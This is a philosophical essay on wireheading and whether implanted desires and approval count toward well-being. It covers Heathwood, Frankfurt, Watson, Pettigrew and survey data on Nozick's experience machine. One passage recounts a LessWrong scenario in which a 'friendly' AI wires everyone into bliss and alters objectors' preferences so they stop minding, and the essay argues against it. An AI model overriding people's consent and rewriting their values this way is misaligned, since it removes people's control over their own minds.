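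John Rawls objected in 1982 to theories that would approve of such a trade. He wrote that they treat people as "bare persons", ready to adopt any new aims and "even to abandon attachments and loyalties" when this promises more satisfaction overall. A preference theorist can reply that a theory of what is good for Arneson need not tell him what to care about. He can love Sam and refuse the pill, even though taking it would make him better off. This reply is consistent, but it implies that staying loyal to Sam makes Arneson's life worse, because he misses the extra satisfaction the pill would have given him, and many people would deny that.

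Another reply is that the two lives contain such different desires that we cannot compare them. If so, we should be neither glad nor sorry, for a friend's sake, that he swallowed the pill by accident. But few people could hear that a friend had stopped loving his family and feel indifferent on his behalf.

A preference theorist could instead refuse to count desires that exist only because of the choice. Dorsey defends a similar restriction on reasons for action. His example is Faith, an air force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She could become one, or she could take a pill that would make her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent, because the reason for taking it would depend on a desire the pill creates.

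Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, suspects that the pill biases our judgement. Suppose that thinking a little longer, without learning anything new, would change Faith's preference in the same way. It would be odd to say that she should stop thinking and apply to be an astronaut. Heathwood also describes Steven, who is severely depressed and will spend the rest of his life in cold Fargo, North Dakota. Two drugs would each cure him, but one would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. He currently doesn't care about the weather. He should clearly take the drug that will make him prefer the cold, yet the only reason to choose it over the other is a preference that the drug will create.

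Heathwood concludes that, from the point of view of self-interest, changing your desires to fit the world is just as good as changing the world to fit your desires. The case of Steven shows that desires created by a choice can count. But Steven has no preference about the weather, so he gives nothing up by taking the drug. Arneson would lose his love for Sam, and Ruth would lose her concern for her brother. A preference theorist could accept what Heathwood says about Steven and still deny that created desires can make up for the loss of existing ones. If they can partly make up for it, so that replacing a desire requires an especially large gain, a sufficiently powerful wire might still provide one.

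### Being attracted to something and being driven to get it

Some preference theorists try to handle the addict's case by asking what kind of desire he has. Heathwood (2019) distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get. In the other sense, she wants only what genuinely attracts her, so that she views it with at least some enthusiasm. Someone who gives up an afternoon's walk to comfort a gloomy acquaintance wants to make the visit in the behavioural sense, but only the walk attracts her.

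Heathwood holds that only genuine attraction matters to well-being. He cites Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees turned off, without any enthusiasm for doing so. Turning on radios does this man no good, and Heathwood reads Parfit's addict in the same way. If the addict takes his morning injection only because something drives him to, his satisfied cravings no longer add 70 points to the sum.

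The distinction also explains why giving up smoking is unpleasant. A man who resists his cravings for a month spends the whole month doing what he most wants to do, in the behavioural sense. A theory based on behavioural desire therefore seems to imply that he had a good month. But he was attracted to the cigarettes he didn't smoke, so on Heathwood's theory the month went badly.

If the drug does appeal to the addict, Heathwood accepts that the addiction benefits him, even if he wishes he were not addicted. In Parfit's story, the addict does not fall ill, need larger doses or worry about his supply. Heathwood thinks giving him the drug is more like introducing someone to a new food or hobby than making him an addict. Heathwood's earlier paper, *The Problem of Defective Desires*, also defends preference theory against the objection that artificially aroused desires should not count.

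Whether the wire benefits Ruth would then depend on what the electrode does. If the electrode made her keep the current on without attracting her to it, she would gain nothing from getting the current. Neuroscientists do find that the pull of a reward and the pleasure taken in it can occur separately. But the surgeon promises bliss. Heathwood believes that a person who is attracted to something, and believes that it is happening, thereby takes pleasure in it. A wire that worked as promised would therefore satisfy the kind of desire that he counts toward well-being. His distinction handles compulsion well, but a preference theorist who adopts it ends up agreeing with the hedonist about Ruth's implant.

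Heathwood also considers a being that has only behavioural desires and plays chess as IBM's computer Deep Blue did. The being tries to win but would not mind losing. He argues that winning does not benefit it, because nothing appeals to it.

### Counting only second-order desires

The addict wishes that he did not crave the drug, so a preference theorist might ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit considered this proposal and found a decisive objection. He held that part of what makes an experience painful is that we want it to stop. Someone in great pain would prefer not to have this desire, since without it the experience would not be painful. If we ignore the desire, we have to conclude that great pain is not bad for the person.

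Other philosophers have suggested counting only second-order desires. That handles this example better, because the person in pain has a frustrated second-order desire not to be in a state she so strongly wants to end. But babies and many animals presumably have no desires about their desires, and pain is surely bad for them.

Neither version helps with Ruth. Under the current, she approves of her craving, as Frankfurt's willing addict approves of his, so a rule that ignores unwanted desires still counts her desire for the current. If only second-order desires count, the implant looks even better, because the loss of her first-order desires does not matter in itself. Parfit's original addict is an easier case because the drug doesn't remove his disapproval of his craving.

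### Wanting to be badly off

Wants about one's own well-being can lead to a contradiction in preference theory even without an implant. Suppose a man in a bar wants a cold beer, salty peanuts and warm weather. He gets little of this, and these desires contribute −6 to his total well-being. He also loathes himself and wants, for its own sake, to be badly off, with a strength of 10. If he is badly off, this desire is satisfied and his total is −6 + 10 = 4, so he is not badly off. If he is not badly off, the desire is frustrated and his total is −6 − 10 = −16, so he is badly off.

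One response is that nobody can have such a desire. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, finds this hard to believe of someone who is full of self-loathing and understands perfectly well what being badly off means. The response would also have to rule out some ordinary-looking pairs of people, because the contradiction returns if A's only desire is for B to be well off and B's only desire is for A to be badly off.

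Skow's solution is to let desires be satisfied by degrees, from −1 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction. Let W be the man's level of well-being, which can range from −M to M. In the simplest version, his desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree −W/M. Then

W = −6 + 10 × (−W/M)

and so

W = −6M/(M + 10)

If M is 20, his well-being is −4. His desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree 0.2, which adds 2 to the original −6. He is badly off, but slightly less so because he is getting some of what he wants.

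The solution works with any formula on which the degree of satisfaction falls continuously as well-being rises, because there will then be a level at which the two sides of the equation are equal. Skow does have to deny that anyone can have a desire to be badly off that is completely satisfied just below zero and not satisfied at all from zero upwards. He thinks this is acceptable, because reflecting on a desire may not tell us exactly what would satisfy it. He suspects that someone who wants to run a marathon in three hours and finishes in 3:01 has partly got what she wanted.

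Skow also mentions the opposite case, in which a person desires only one thing for its own sake, to be well off. Suppose the surgeon left Ruth with only this desire, at a strength of 10. If desires are simply satisfied or frustrated, she scores 10 on the assumption that she is well off and −10 on the assumption that she is badly off, so each assumption confirms itself. She has no other desires that could settle which is right, and Skow suggests that there may be no fact of the matter about how well off such a person is.

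## Whether to choose what one wants to want

Under preference theory, whatever desires Ruth has count, and the surgeon can give her new ones. One could also defend her old desires by arguing that some desires have more authority than others. When a smoker craves a cigarette and wishes she didn't, most people side with the wish. If meta-wants, or wants about wants, generally have this authority, Ruth should ask herself before the operation what she wants to want, and her answer should count for more than any craving. But the implant will change that answer too. We need to know where a meta-want gets its authority, and whether it would have any if an electrode produced it.

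### Frankfurt's three addicts

In his 1971 paper (reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982), Frankfurt described three addicts, one unwilling, one wanton and one willing, who have the same irresistible physical craving. The unwilling addict sides with his desire to refrain, and Frankfurt thought that this makes the desire more truly his own and withdraws him from the craving. He can therefore sensibly complain that a force other than himself makes him take the drug, even though the craving is literally his.

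The wanton addict may feel the same conflict but doesn't care which desire he acts on. The willing addict would try to revive his craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt thought that his craving moves him both because he is addicted and because he wants it to, and that he may therefore be morally responsible for taking the drug.

In a footnote to the same paper, Frankfurt imagines that somebody else deliberately addicted the willing addict. He compares this with two people who each flick a switch at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light. Each is fully responsible for the light, though neither is solely responsible. The addict and the person who addicted him may likewise both be fully responsible for his taking the drug. On this view, the surgeon's part in Ruth's craving would not make it any less hers.

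Frankfurt still held this view three decades later. In his lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), he argued that people become responsible for their characters by accepting them as their own, whether or not they produced them. He thought the harmony of desires that makes a will free could come from blind chance or from causes unrelated to a person's wishes. He also denied that a desire by itself gives anyone a reason to act. A father who has a sudden impulse to kill his beloved son doesn't have even a weak reason to do it, because he rejects the impulse. Parfit's addict, who wishes he were free of his morning craving, might likewise have no reason to satisfy it. But Ruth accepts her craving while under the current, so she has a reason to keep the current on under Frankfurt's theory.

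### Lewis on valuing

In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1989) used a similar structure, defining valuing something as desiring to desire it. He held that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. A thoughtful addict may desire his high but hate desiring it, and he may not desire ordinary sobriety but wish that he did. Lewis concluded that such an addict values sobriety but not the high.

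On this definition, Ruth values the current while she is under it, because she wants to go on wanting it. It does not follow that the current is a value, since she may not be judging under ideal conditions. Lewis thought that conditions are ideal for valuing something when we imagine it as fully and vividly as possible. Neither version of Ruth meets that standard very well. Before the operation, she cannot vividly imagine constant bliss. Afterwards she knows the bliss perfectly, but she remembers carpentry, if at all, without its appeal.

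Lewis's definition also requires an account of who "we" are. If "we" means people in general, one woman's implant makes no difference to what is valuable, though it might if everyone had the implant.

### Why a higher-order want might have no special authority

The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants to act on the desire to refrain. Frankfurt treats this last, second-order desire as settling the matter, but Watson objected in 1975 that it is just one more desire. The addict might not care which of his second-order desires prevails, which would make him a wanton with respect to them. A third-order desire would not help, because the same objection would apply to it.

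"What You (Want to)\* Want" (Graham, 2022) starts from the idea that you can do what you want but can't want what you want. This is not quite right, because addicts sometimes manage to stop wanting a drug, and people who want to like classical music or broccoli sometimes succeed. The claim that you can't want to want what you want has fewer exceptions, though someone could still decide to stop wanting to like classical music. Each added "want to" brings the statement closer to being true, because everyone eventually reaches a want they don't control, and Graham thinks three or four must be enough in practice.

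Graham's limit applies to what people can do to themselves. A surgeon with a good enough electrode could alter any want that Ruth cannot alter herself, so moving up another level of wants would not protect her.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971, writing that when a person commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. Watson replied that simply refusing to go any higher is arbitrary. Adrian Piper likewise argued that nobody can just decide whether any questions remain. If a person stops examining herself because she lacks the stamina to continue, that does not give authority to the desire at which she stopped.

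Frankfurt later gave two better answers, which Peeters (2016) traces in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. One compares self-examination to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column several times could always do it again, but stopping is not arbitrary if the results agree and he has no reason to expect a different one. The other answer, from 1992, is that a person identifies with a desire when she is "satisfied" with it, meaning only that nothing in her tends towards changing it. Satisfaction requires no further attitude, so the regress never begins.

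Peeters objects that a person might have no tendency to change because she is depressed, bored or resigned, and that such satisfaction looks much like the wanton's indifference. Frankfurt accepts part of this, saying that we can take on our desires "in weary resignation" as well as with approval. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare likewise explain that by identification he means acceptance, which need not include endorsement.

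Both answers stop the regress, but neither protects Ruth. Rechecking a sum is worthwhile because a mistake would probably show up as a different total, but a calculator stuck on 40 gives 40 every time. Ruth's desires under the current agree at every level because one device has arranged them all, so their agreement is like the stuck calculator's repeated answer. She is also satisfied in Frankfurt's sense, since the implant has removed any tendency to change.

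Watson instead distinguished desiring something from valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath without seeing even a slight reason to do it. Her values are the principles and aims she would say, in a calm and honest moment, make up a good life. She can question any of them, but only by relying on others, so she cannot step back from all of them at once. On Watson's account, the questioning ends there, and no series of higher and higher desires is needed.

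Watson noticed that some desires, like alcohol, distort judgement for as long as they last. While a person has such a desire, she thinks its object is worth having, though she thinks otherwise before and after. She can discover this by waiting for the desire to pass. If the current never stops, Ruth will never get that chance. Watson also admitted that his theory, like Frankfurt's, has trouble with people such as the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose society has conditioned them to be content with their lives.

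### The argument that stimulation undermines meta-wants

We can now state the case against relying on Ruth's approval more exactly:

1. A meta-want has authority over a first-order want because the person forms it from a standpoint at which she could still reject the first-order want.
2. Direct stimulation strengthens a want without going through that standpoint.
3. Stimulation can also alter the standpoint, so that the person approves of the want whether or not it is good for her.
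4. If she would have approved either way, her approval is not evidence that the change was good for her.
5. Therefore, the approval of someone whose standpoint the stimulation has altered in this way is not evidence that the change was good for her.

Premise 4 follows from the ordinary rule for updating on evidence. To find the new odds that a change was good, multiply the old odds by

P(she approves, if the change was good) ÷ P(she approves, if the change was bad)

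Suppose 90% of apprentices who are well suited to carpentry are glad they took it up, and so are 30% of those who are badly suited to it. If Ruth is glad, that triples the odds that carpentry suits her. Everyone who gets the implant is glad of it, whether or not it suits them, so both probabilities are 100%, the ratio is 1, and her being glad does not change the odds. The argument shows only that we have to find out in some other way whether the implant was bad for her, not that it was. A hedonist could accept all of this, because hedonists recommend the implant for its pleasure and do not need Ruth's approval as evidence.

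Premise 1 is the most open to challenge. Ruth did not choose to love her brother and could not stop by deciding to. Frankfurt insists that love is not under our voluntary control, and that we cannot have whatever will we want just by asking for it. If wants have authority only when we could reject them, love might seem to have none. But a person can reject a want he cannot get rid of, as the unwilling addict rejects his craving. Ruth could in principle come to see her devotion as a burden and wish to be free of it, even if it continued, so it is significant that she doesn't wish this.

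A second challenge is that Ruth's parents, schooling and genes shaped her standpoint long before any surgeon did. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that if autonomy required people to create their values from nothing, nobody would be autonomous, and proposes that it requires only the capacity to assess those values critically. Premise 1 is plausible if we read it this way. A daughter raised to admire hard work can still decide later that her parents overdid it, but Ruth's implant is designed to make such a decision impossible.

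The same test applies to Ruth's refusal. If she would reject any change to her desires, however good, her refusal is no better evidence than her later approval. But she would be glad to lose her craving for cigarettes, so her refusal of this change counts as some evidence.

### Four people with electrodes

The argument applies differently to different people. In the table below, the unwilling wirehead is someone who cannot stop pressing the switch and hates it. The willing wirehead is Ruth's cousin Tom, who cares only about how his life feels and thought for years before getting a wire. Ruth has the surgeon's implant. Nora is so severely depressed that almost nothing appeals to her, and she asks for stimulation because she wants to want things again.

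| Case | What the person wants | What the person wants to want | Where the meta-want came from | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling wirehead | The current | Anything but the current | The person's earlier life; it survived the current | Counts against the current |
| Willing wirehead (Tom) | The current | The current | His earlier life | Counts in favour, for Tom |
| Installed meta-want (Ruth) | The current | The current | The current | Nothing either way |
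| Depressed patient (Nora) | Very little, until the treatment works | Ordinary things, such as food and company | Her earlier life; it survived the depression | Counts in favour |

The unwilling wirehead is in some ways worse off than Ruth, but his testimony is more reliable. His device took control of his behaviour without affecting his judgement, so we can believe him when he says that he wants it to stop.

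Tom and Ruth would give an interviewer the same answers. Each wants the current, approves of wanting it, and would resist its removal. Frankfurt considers only how a person's desires fit together at the time, so on his view there is no difference between them. To tell them apart, we have to know what each thought beforehand. Even Tom's approval counts mainly because he formed it before the operation, since repeating it afterwards adds nothing if the wire would have made him approve anyway.

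Nora's case shows that stimulation does not always work against meta-wants. She resembles Frankfurt's doctor, who wanted to feel a craving he did not have, except that she wants to act on her new desires. Watson's account of appetite helps explain what she is missing. People value having an appetite as well as satisfying it, which is why a eunuch may grieve for a desire he no longer feels, and why we would lose something if tasteless capsules nourished us and stopped us from feeling hungry.

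Psychiatrists have tried deep brain stimulation on patients like Nora. If it works as she hopes, it will restore her ability to want things but not determine what she wants. She might enjoy gardening again but still dislike her job. She might also find that the treatment makes her restless and ask her doctors to turn it down. If the device instead gave her a craving for more stimulation and made her approve of the craving, she would belong in the same row as Ruth.

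Depression can also distort a standpoint. Another patient might be so ill that she does not even want to want anything, and so refuses treatment. Her refusal could be as poor a guide as Ruth's approval, because the illness may have produced it whether or not treatment would help. A person's desires before an intervention are therefore not always more trustworthy than the ones she has afterwards.

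### Education, habit and medicine

Schools, habits and drugs all change what people want, and few people object to all of them. If wireheading is different, some feature must distinguish it from the influences people accept.

Prior endorsement doesn't separate the wire from school, though some people do endorse changes to their desires in advance. *Frankfurt on Caring and Wholeheartedness* describes Martin, who has tried to spend more time with his family and finds it a chore. He resolves to come to care about the things they care about. If he succeeds, he will have changed his desires in a way that he wanted. But children do not endorse their education before they receive it, and Ruth did agree to her implant, which matters a good deal to whether anyone wronged her.

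Reversibility is no better a test if it means only that somebody could undo the change. Nobody can unlearn how to read, but that is no objection to literacy. Ruth's implant has an off switch, but she will never want to use it. An implant that switched itself off for a month every year would be more useful. It would give her the cool moments that Watson's test requires, provided that her old concerns came back and withdrawal did not also distort her judgement.

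A more promising difference is whether the new want responds to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* reports that, as Bernard Berofsky observes, many psychologists and psychiatrists think certain inner states undermine autonomy because they persist regardless of experience. Ruth's interest in carpentry would probably weaken if she turned out to have no talent for it or if the dust damaged her lungs. Her desire for the current would stay the same whatever she learned about the surgeon, her brother or herself.

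This criterion needs some care, because love is also rather unresponsive to reasons. Frankfurt points out that parents love children in whom they see no particular merit, and that they do not reason their way to that love. But love makes people attentive to other kinds of reasons. Because Ruth loves her brother, news about his illness changes what she does. The current would give her nothing to learn about and nothing to do except protect the supply. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza add a condition, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a morally responsible agent must take responsibility for the process that produces her actions and see herself as a fair target for praise and blame. Ruth might well say that she does, but the implant would make her say so, so this condition needs the same protection against manipulation as the others.

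The content of the new want could also make the difference. Imagine the surgeon's device made a selfish man kind overnight, without his thinking it over. Many people would find this less troubling than Ruth's implant, though the method is the same. This suggests some of the objection to the wire concerns what it makes people want. But we would have to judge the kind man's life by what we think of kindness, and his sincere approval of the change would still be no evidence that it was good.

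Responsiveness to reasons therefore seems to best explain why we can trust some people's approval of their new wants and not others'. It also fits a remark the Dalai Lama reportedly made to neuroscientists in 2005, quoted in HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism*. He said he would be the first patient if a riskless electrode could free people from negative emotions "without impairing intelligence and the critical mind". An electrode that met this condition would leave him able to change his mind about it.

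### Whether refusing the wire can be a mistake

In January 2010, users of the website LessWrong argued about whether people who do not want to wirehead might be wrong. The dispute began with *Welcome to Heaven*, a post by a user called denisbider. It imagines a "friendly" AI, designed to act in humanity's interests, that can keep everyone safe until the end of the universe. Since pleasure would no longer distract anyone from survival, denisbider saw no reason for people not to spend the whole time in bliss. The AI would not give people who object a world to play in, because that would use up resources that could keep more creatures blissful. They would not mind for long, since the AI could change their preferences.

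Kaj Sotala's *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* (2010) answered the related argument that we might be wrong to refuse wireheading because our wireheaded selves would prefer to be wireheaded. Sotala replied that their preference depends on how we define the procedure. We could wire people so that they craved the current, enjoyed it but did not care whether it continued, or enjoyed every minute but wanted it to stop. If someone wants the current only after she is wired, that is because the wire has changed her, not because she has discovered that she was wrong.

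Sotala imagined an "anti-wirehead" to show how little a wirehead's later preference proves. This man has been rewired to be in excruciating pain and to seek to stay that way. If the pain stops, he compulsively tries to get it back. Hardly anyone would say that he was mistaken in not wanting this before the rewiring. Yet his later preference is as strong as any wirehead's and came about in the same way.

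Commenters objected that Sotala's title claimed too much. People can be wrong about almost anything, including their own minds, and Frankfurt's 1971 paper allows that people can have unconscious desires and deceive themselves about what they want. One commenter described a man who does not want to try sushi, tries it after a friend persuades him, and then eats it all the time. It seems natural to say that he was mistaken. The same commenter contrasted him with a committed vegetarian who is forced to eat beef and likes it so much that he cannot stop, though it causes him great distress. The vegetarian was right not to want beef, because he had a reason that did not depend on the taste.

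Another commenter suggested that refusing sushi differs from refusing the wire. The man who refuses sushi wrongly expects it to taste disgusting, but someone who refuses the wire usually knows it would feel wonderful, so her decision already takes the pleasure into account.

Wei Dai, whose earlier comment had prompted Sotala's post, said that Sotala had misdescribed it. He had not appealed to the preferences of people who were already wireheaded. He had suggested that an AI might work out what we would want if we knew what the wire felt like. He listed several ways in which wants can change and sorted them by whether they are acceptable:

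- Acceptable: learning new evidence, settling a question of logic, correcting an old error of reasoning.
- Unacceptable: making a new error, suffering brain damage.
- Depends on the case: forgetting something, deliberately modifying one's brain.

Wei Dai counted learning what the wire feels like as new evidence. In his example, you choose a red ice cream over a blue one because you like red, without having tasted either. A reliable AI then predicts that you would choose the blue one if you knew how both tasted. Dai thought you should surely switch. Sotala agreed, because he already wanted good ice cream and the prediction would help him get it. But if he had wanted the best ice cream that was not blue, the prediction would have made no difference. He thought most people who refuse the wire similarly want the best life that does not come from a wire.

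Sotala also doubted that the AI could supply the missing knowledge. People already know as an abstract fact that the wire would feel better than anything else, but they don't know how it feels. Sotala thought that a memory of bliss would not bring the bliss back. Someone who remembered it might feel longing, sadness or nothing, depending on what else was in her mind. If the AI added a longing to return along with the memory, it would be altering her again.

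Sotala is right that changing a preference is not the same as correcting it, though the claim in his title is too strong. If Ruth refuses because she thinks she will be bored under the current, she is mistaken, and someone should tell her. If she refuses because she wants to be of use to her brother, how good the current feels is irrelevant to her reason. She might still be wrong about what is good for her, as a hedonist would say, but not about what she wants.

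Even if Ruth is mistaken, it does not follow that anyone may override her. The commenter rwallace argued that nobody, whether a neighbour, a doctor, the government or a genie, may rewire a person's brain without her informed consent beforehand. By the same rule, if Wei Dai chose the wire, rwallace would think he was missing a lot but would have no right to disconnect him by force. Wei Dai replied that he had never proposed forcing anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* describes a similar claim, that power over matters within a person's own sphere is illegitimate unless she authorises it.

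The consent rule has two difficult cases. Asked about people whose mental disabilities prevent them from consenting, rwallace said the disability would have to be repaired first, which means changing a brain without permission. The anti-wirehead would refuse to let anyone end his pain, so a strict rule of consent would leave him in it, a problem Sotala had pointed out in the post. The rule could allow an exception when a person's refusal comes from a standpoint that somebody has tampered with. A rescuer could then free the anti-wirehead, and perhaps also disconnect Ruth, whose wants before the operation were her own. The exception would not allow denisbider's AI to wire people who refuse. The AI could promise that they would all be grateful, but their gratitude would not justify the wiring, because the AI has the power to make them grateful.

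### Choosing on behalf of someone you have not yet become

People considering a big change in their lives have to choose before they know what they will come to want, even when nobody is altering their brains. Three recent philosophers have asked how such a choice can be rational.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul considers experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and also change what she cares about. Her examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. In the vampire example, your friends who have become vampires all recommend it, but they are vampires now, and you cannot tell whether their enthusiasm would mean anything to you as a human. Standard rational choice theory requires you to estimate how good each outcome would be for you. Paul argues that you cannot do this because you don't know what being a vampire is like.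 She suggests that you can instead choose based on whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become.

Wired people would be much like Paul's vampires, so Ruth should be just as cautious about their recommendations. But Paul's suggestion gives her only a weak reason to accept. A parent goes on discovering things for decades, whereas Ruth, under a steady current, would learn what bliss is like in the first few minutes and then have nothing more to discover and no wish to discover it. If curiosity is her motive, a short trial would satisfy it better than a lifetime, provided the trial left her able to stop. Nora is in an easier position than either Ruth or the would-be vampire, because she was not always depressed and remembers something of what wanting things was like.

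Agnes Callard thinks that Paul's picture of a single decision leaves out most of how people change. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who work towards values that they only partly grasp. A student takes a music class because she wants to come to love classical music, though she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. She can't fully explain why she bothers, because she will understand the real reason only when she has learned to hear what is in the music. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic". The student acts on them while admitting that her understanding is inadequate, and she expects her later self to correct it.

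Ruth's apprenticeship fits this description. She planes boards badly, trusts her teacher's eye over her own, and gradually comes to see why a good joint matters. The implant would leave out all of that learning. An aspirant acquires her new value through her own efforts to understand it. A monk who meditates for years may aspire to bliss in this way, but Ruth would only have to lie still. Callard explains how people can be responsible for the values they end up with, but says less about whether those values are good for them. A person who cares only about the result could therefore admit that getting the implant isn't aspiration and still want it.

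Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), keeps the standard theory of choice and changes whose values go into it. A person has past, present and future selves who may value different things. Pettigrew proposes that she rank her options by a weighted average of what these selves value:

V = w₁ × (past self's rating) + w₂ × (present self's rating) + w₃ × (future self's rating)

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose Ruth's past and present selves each rate a life of carpentry at 8 out of 10 and the wired life at 1. If she refuses the implant, her future self will rate the life of carpentry at 7. If she accepts, her future self will rate the wired life at 10. With equal weights, refusing scores (8 + 8 + 7) ÷ 3, or about 7.7, and accepting scores (1 + 1 + 10) ÷ 3, or 4. She should refuse. On these ratings, accepting comes out ahead only if her future self gets more than 70%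 of the weight.

The future might well get that much weight. If Ruth is twenty-five, will live to seventy-five, and counts every year since she was fifteen equally, then fifty of the sixty years are still to come, and the future gets 83% of the weight. Accepting then scores 8.5 and refusing about 7.2. Ruth could instead give all the weight to her present self, as some artificial agents are designed to do to protect their goals, but then she could never take account of the person she will become.

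Pettigrew leaves people a good deal of freedom in choosing their weights, so Ruth might give less weight to selves who have little in common with her. The wired Ruth would share none of her plans and hardly any of her concerns. If a wired year counts for a fifth as much as an ordinary one, the fifty wired years weigh as much as the ten she has already lived. The implant's score then drops to 5.5, so she should refuse.

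All of this depends on the questionable assumption that different selves' ratings are on a common scale. In the comments under Sotala's post, one reader suggested judging a change by both the old values and the new, and trusting whichever gives the worse result. Another replied that multiplying all of one self's ratings by 0.01 leaves that self's preferences unchanged but makes its ratings always the lowest. Averages have a similar weakness. If the surgeon could make the wired Ruth rate her life at 100 on the scale that the others use, the implant would score 50.5 even with the reduced weights. Ruth could prevent this by capping every self's ratings at 10, but then an overjoyed future self would count for no more than a merely content one who also rated her life at 10.

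## Surveys of what people say they would choose

Nozick's argument depends on most people refusing his machine. The case for trusting meta-wants similarly draws on our sympathy for the addict who wishes he were free of his craving. Surveys have tested both reactions. Most people refuse the machine, but often for reasons that have little to do with valuing contact with reality. Their sympathy for the addict seems to depend on what he craves.

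### Who refuses the machine

Weijers gave questionnaires to first-year students in four marketing and philosophy classes for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 scenario, 66 (84%) preferred reality to the machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) used a shorter version, in which the customer floats in a tank for life without knowing it and has almost only pleasant experiences, and 71% refused the tank.

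Philosophers answer in much the same way. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that, of 1,642 philosophers surveyed in 2020, 77% said they would not enter the experience machine or leaned towards no, and 13% said they would or leaned towards yes. The editors later wondered in PhilPeople's *Editors' thoughts* whether they should have asked if entering is rational. Someone could think it rational and still be unable to face it.

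Many people refuse the machine for reasons that the thought experiment rules out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34% of Weijers's refusers rejected something the scenario stipulates, for instance by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, and 9% thought that coming out every two years would be depressing. Weijers also discounted students who found the machine scary or unnatural, which seems unfair, since the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's reasons for refusing.

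Training in philosophy doesn't seem to do much to prevent mistakes of this kind. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found them among 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople who did. For example, one philosopher refused the machine because a girlfriend would be sad. These figures rely on the reasons people write down, and Weijers admits that the real cause of a judgement may be unconscious.

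### Telling people they are already inside

Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are, best explains the refusals. Nozick's offer cannot test this, because anyone who refuses it keeps both reality and their present life. In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested separating the two by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in.

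Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine a stranger telling them that their brains had been plugged into an experience machine by mistake, and that a program had produced everything they remembered. They could stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to their real lives. In one version, they were really in a maximum-security prison, and in another, they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each version had 24 participants.

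Different motives predict different answers:

| | Enter Nozick's machine? | Leave the machine for prison? | Leave the machine for Monaco? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who cares only about pleasure | Enters | Stays | Leaves, if Monaco is more pleasant |
| Someone who puts reality first | Refuses | Leaves | Leaves |
| Someone who wants things to stay as they are | Refuses | Stays | Stays |
| What students chose | 84% refused | 87% stayed | 50% stayed |

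Commentators usually compare the 84% who chose reality in Weijers's survey with the 13% (3 of 24) of De Brigard's students who chose it when it meant prison. That comparison exaggerates status quo bias, because prison is a good reason to stay in the machine whatever one thinks of reality, and De Brigard never gave Nozick's own scenario to the same students. The Monaco version is better evidence of the bias, though it rests on only 24 responses. Leaving would bring both reality and riches, but half the students still stayed, which neither a love of pleasure nor a love of reality explains.

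De Brigard also told some students only that life outside was not at all like the life they had known, and 59% of them said they would stay. Basil Smith (2011) asked a more varied group in two countries a similar question that put more emphasis on having to start again, and 71% said they would stay. So the result does not seem to be limited to students.

It may not show a *bias*, because anyone who leaves the machine loses everyone she knows, and wanting to keep one's family is not irrational. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested this on American adults who do paid tasks online. He told them to ignore the effects on other people and say what would be best for themselves. Of 140 who considered a machine for one person, 42% said they should accept. Another 101 read the same description, plus a statement that all their family and friends had already moved into their own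 machines, and 68% said they should accept.

For many people, then, "reality" in Nozick's question partly means particular people. Ruth's wish to be there for her brother is a reason of this kind for refusing the implant.

In the same survey, people who had recently felt depressed or were interested in virtual reality seemed more likely to accept the machine. Weijers tested many such variables without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance.

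### What remains of the preference for reality

Weijers's main attempt to remove the status quo from the choice used a scenario about a stranger called Boris. Boris learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. About 55% of 77 students chose the machine when asked what would be best for Boris himself. With a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be from 43% to 66%.

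This is about 40 points higher than the share who would enter Nozick's machine. In his 2018 talk, Weijers divided the difference into three steps. Removing distracting details from Nozick's wording accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and giving the stranger a past in both worlds for another 12. Only the last step isolates the preference for the status quo, though choosing for a stranger probably weakens that preference too. An earlier run in 2011 gave a similar estimate for the last step. In that run, 60% of 124 answers favored the machine when the stranger had lived in both worlds, compared with 48% of 93 when he was only offered a place in it.

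Status quo bias therefore seems real, but it explains less of the refusal than the contrast between 84% and 13% suggests. Weijers concludes only that his least biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, thinks the evidence still counts against hedonism. Boris's machine is far more pleasant than his real life, so someone who values reality, but values pleasure more, could send him back to the machine. De Brigard's results fit this, since more students stayed when leaving meant prison than when it meant Monaco, and the status quo was the same in both cases. When Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 of 81 people chose reality for him. Most of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

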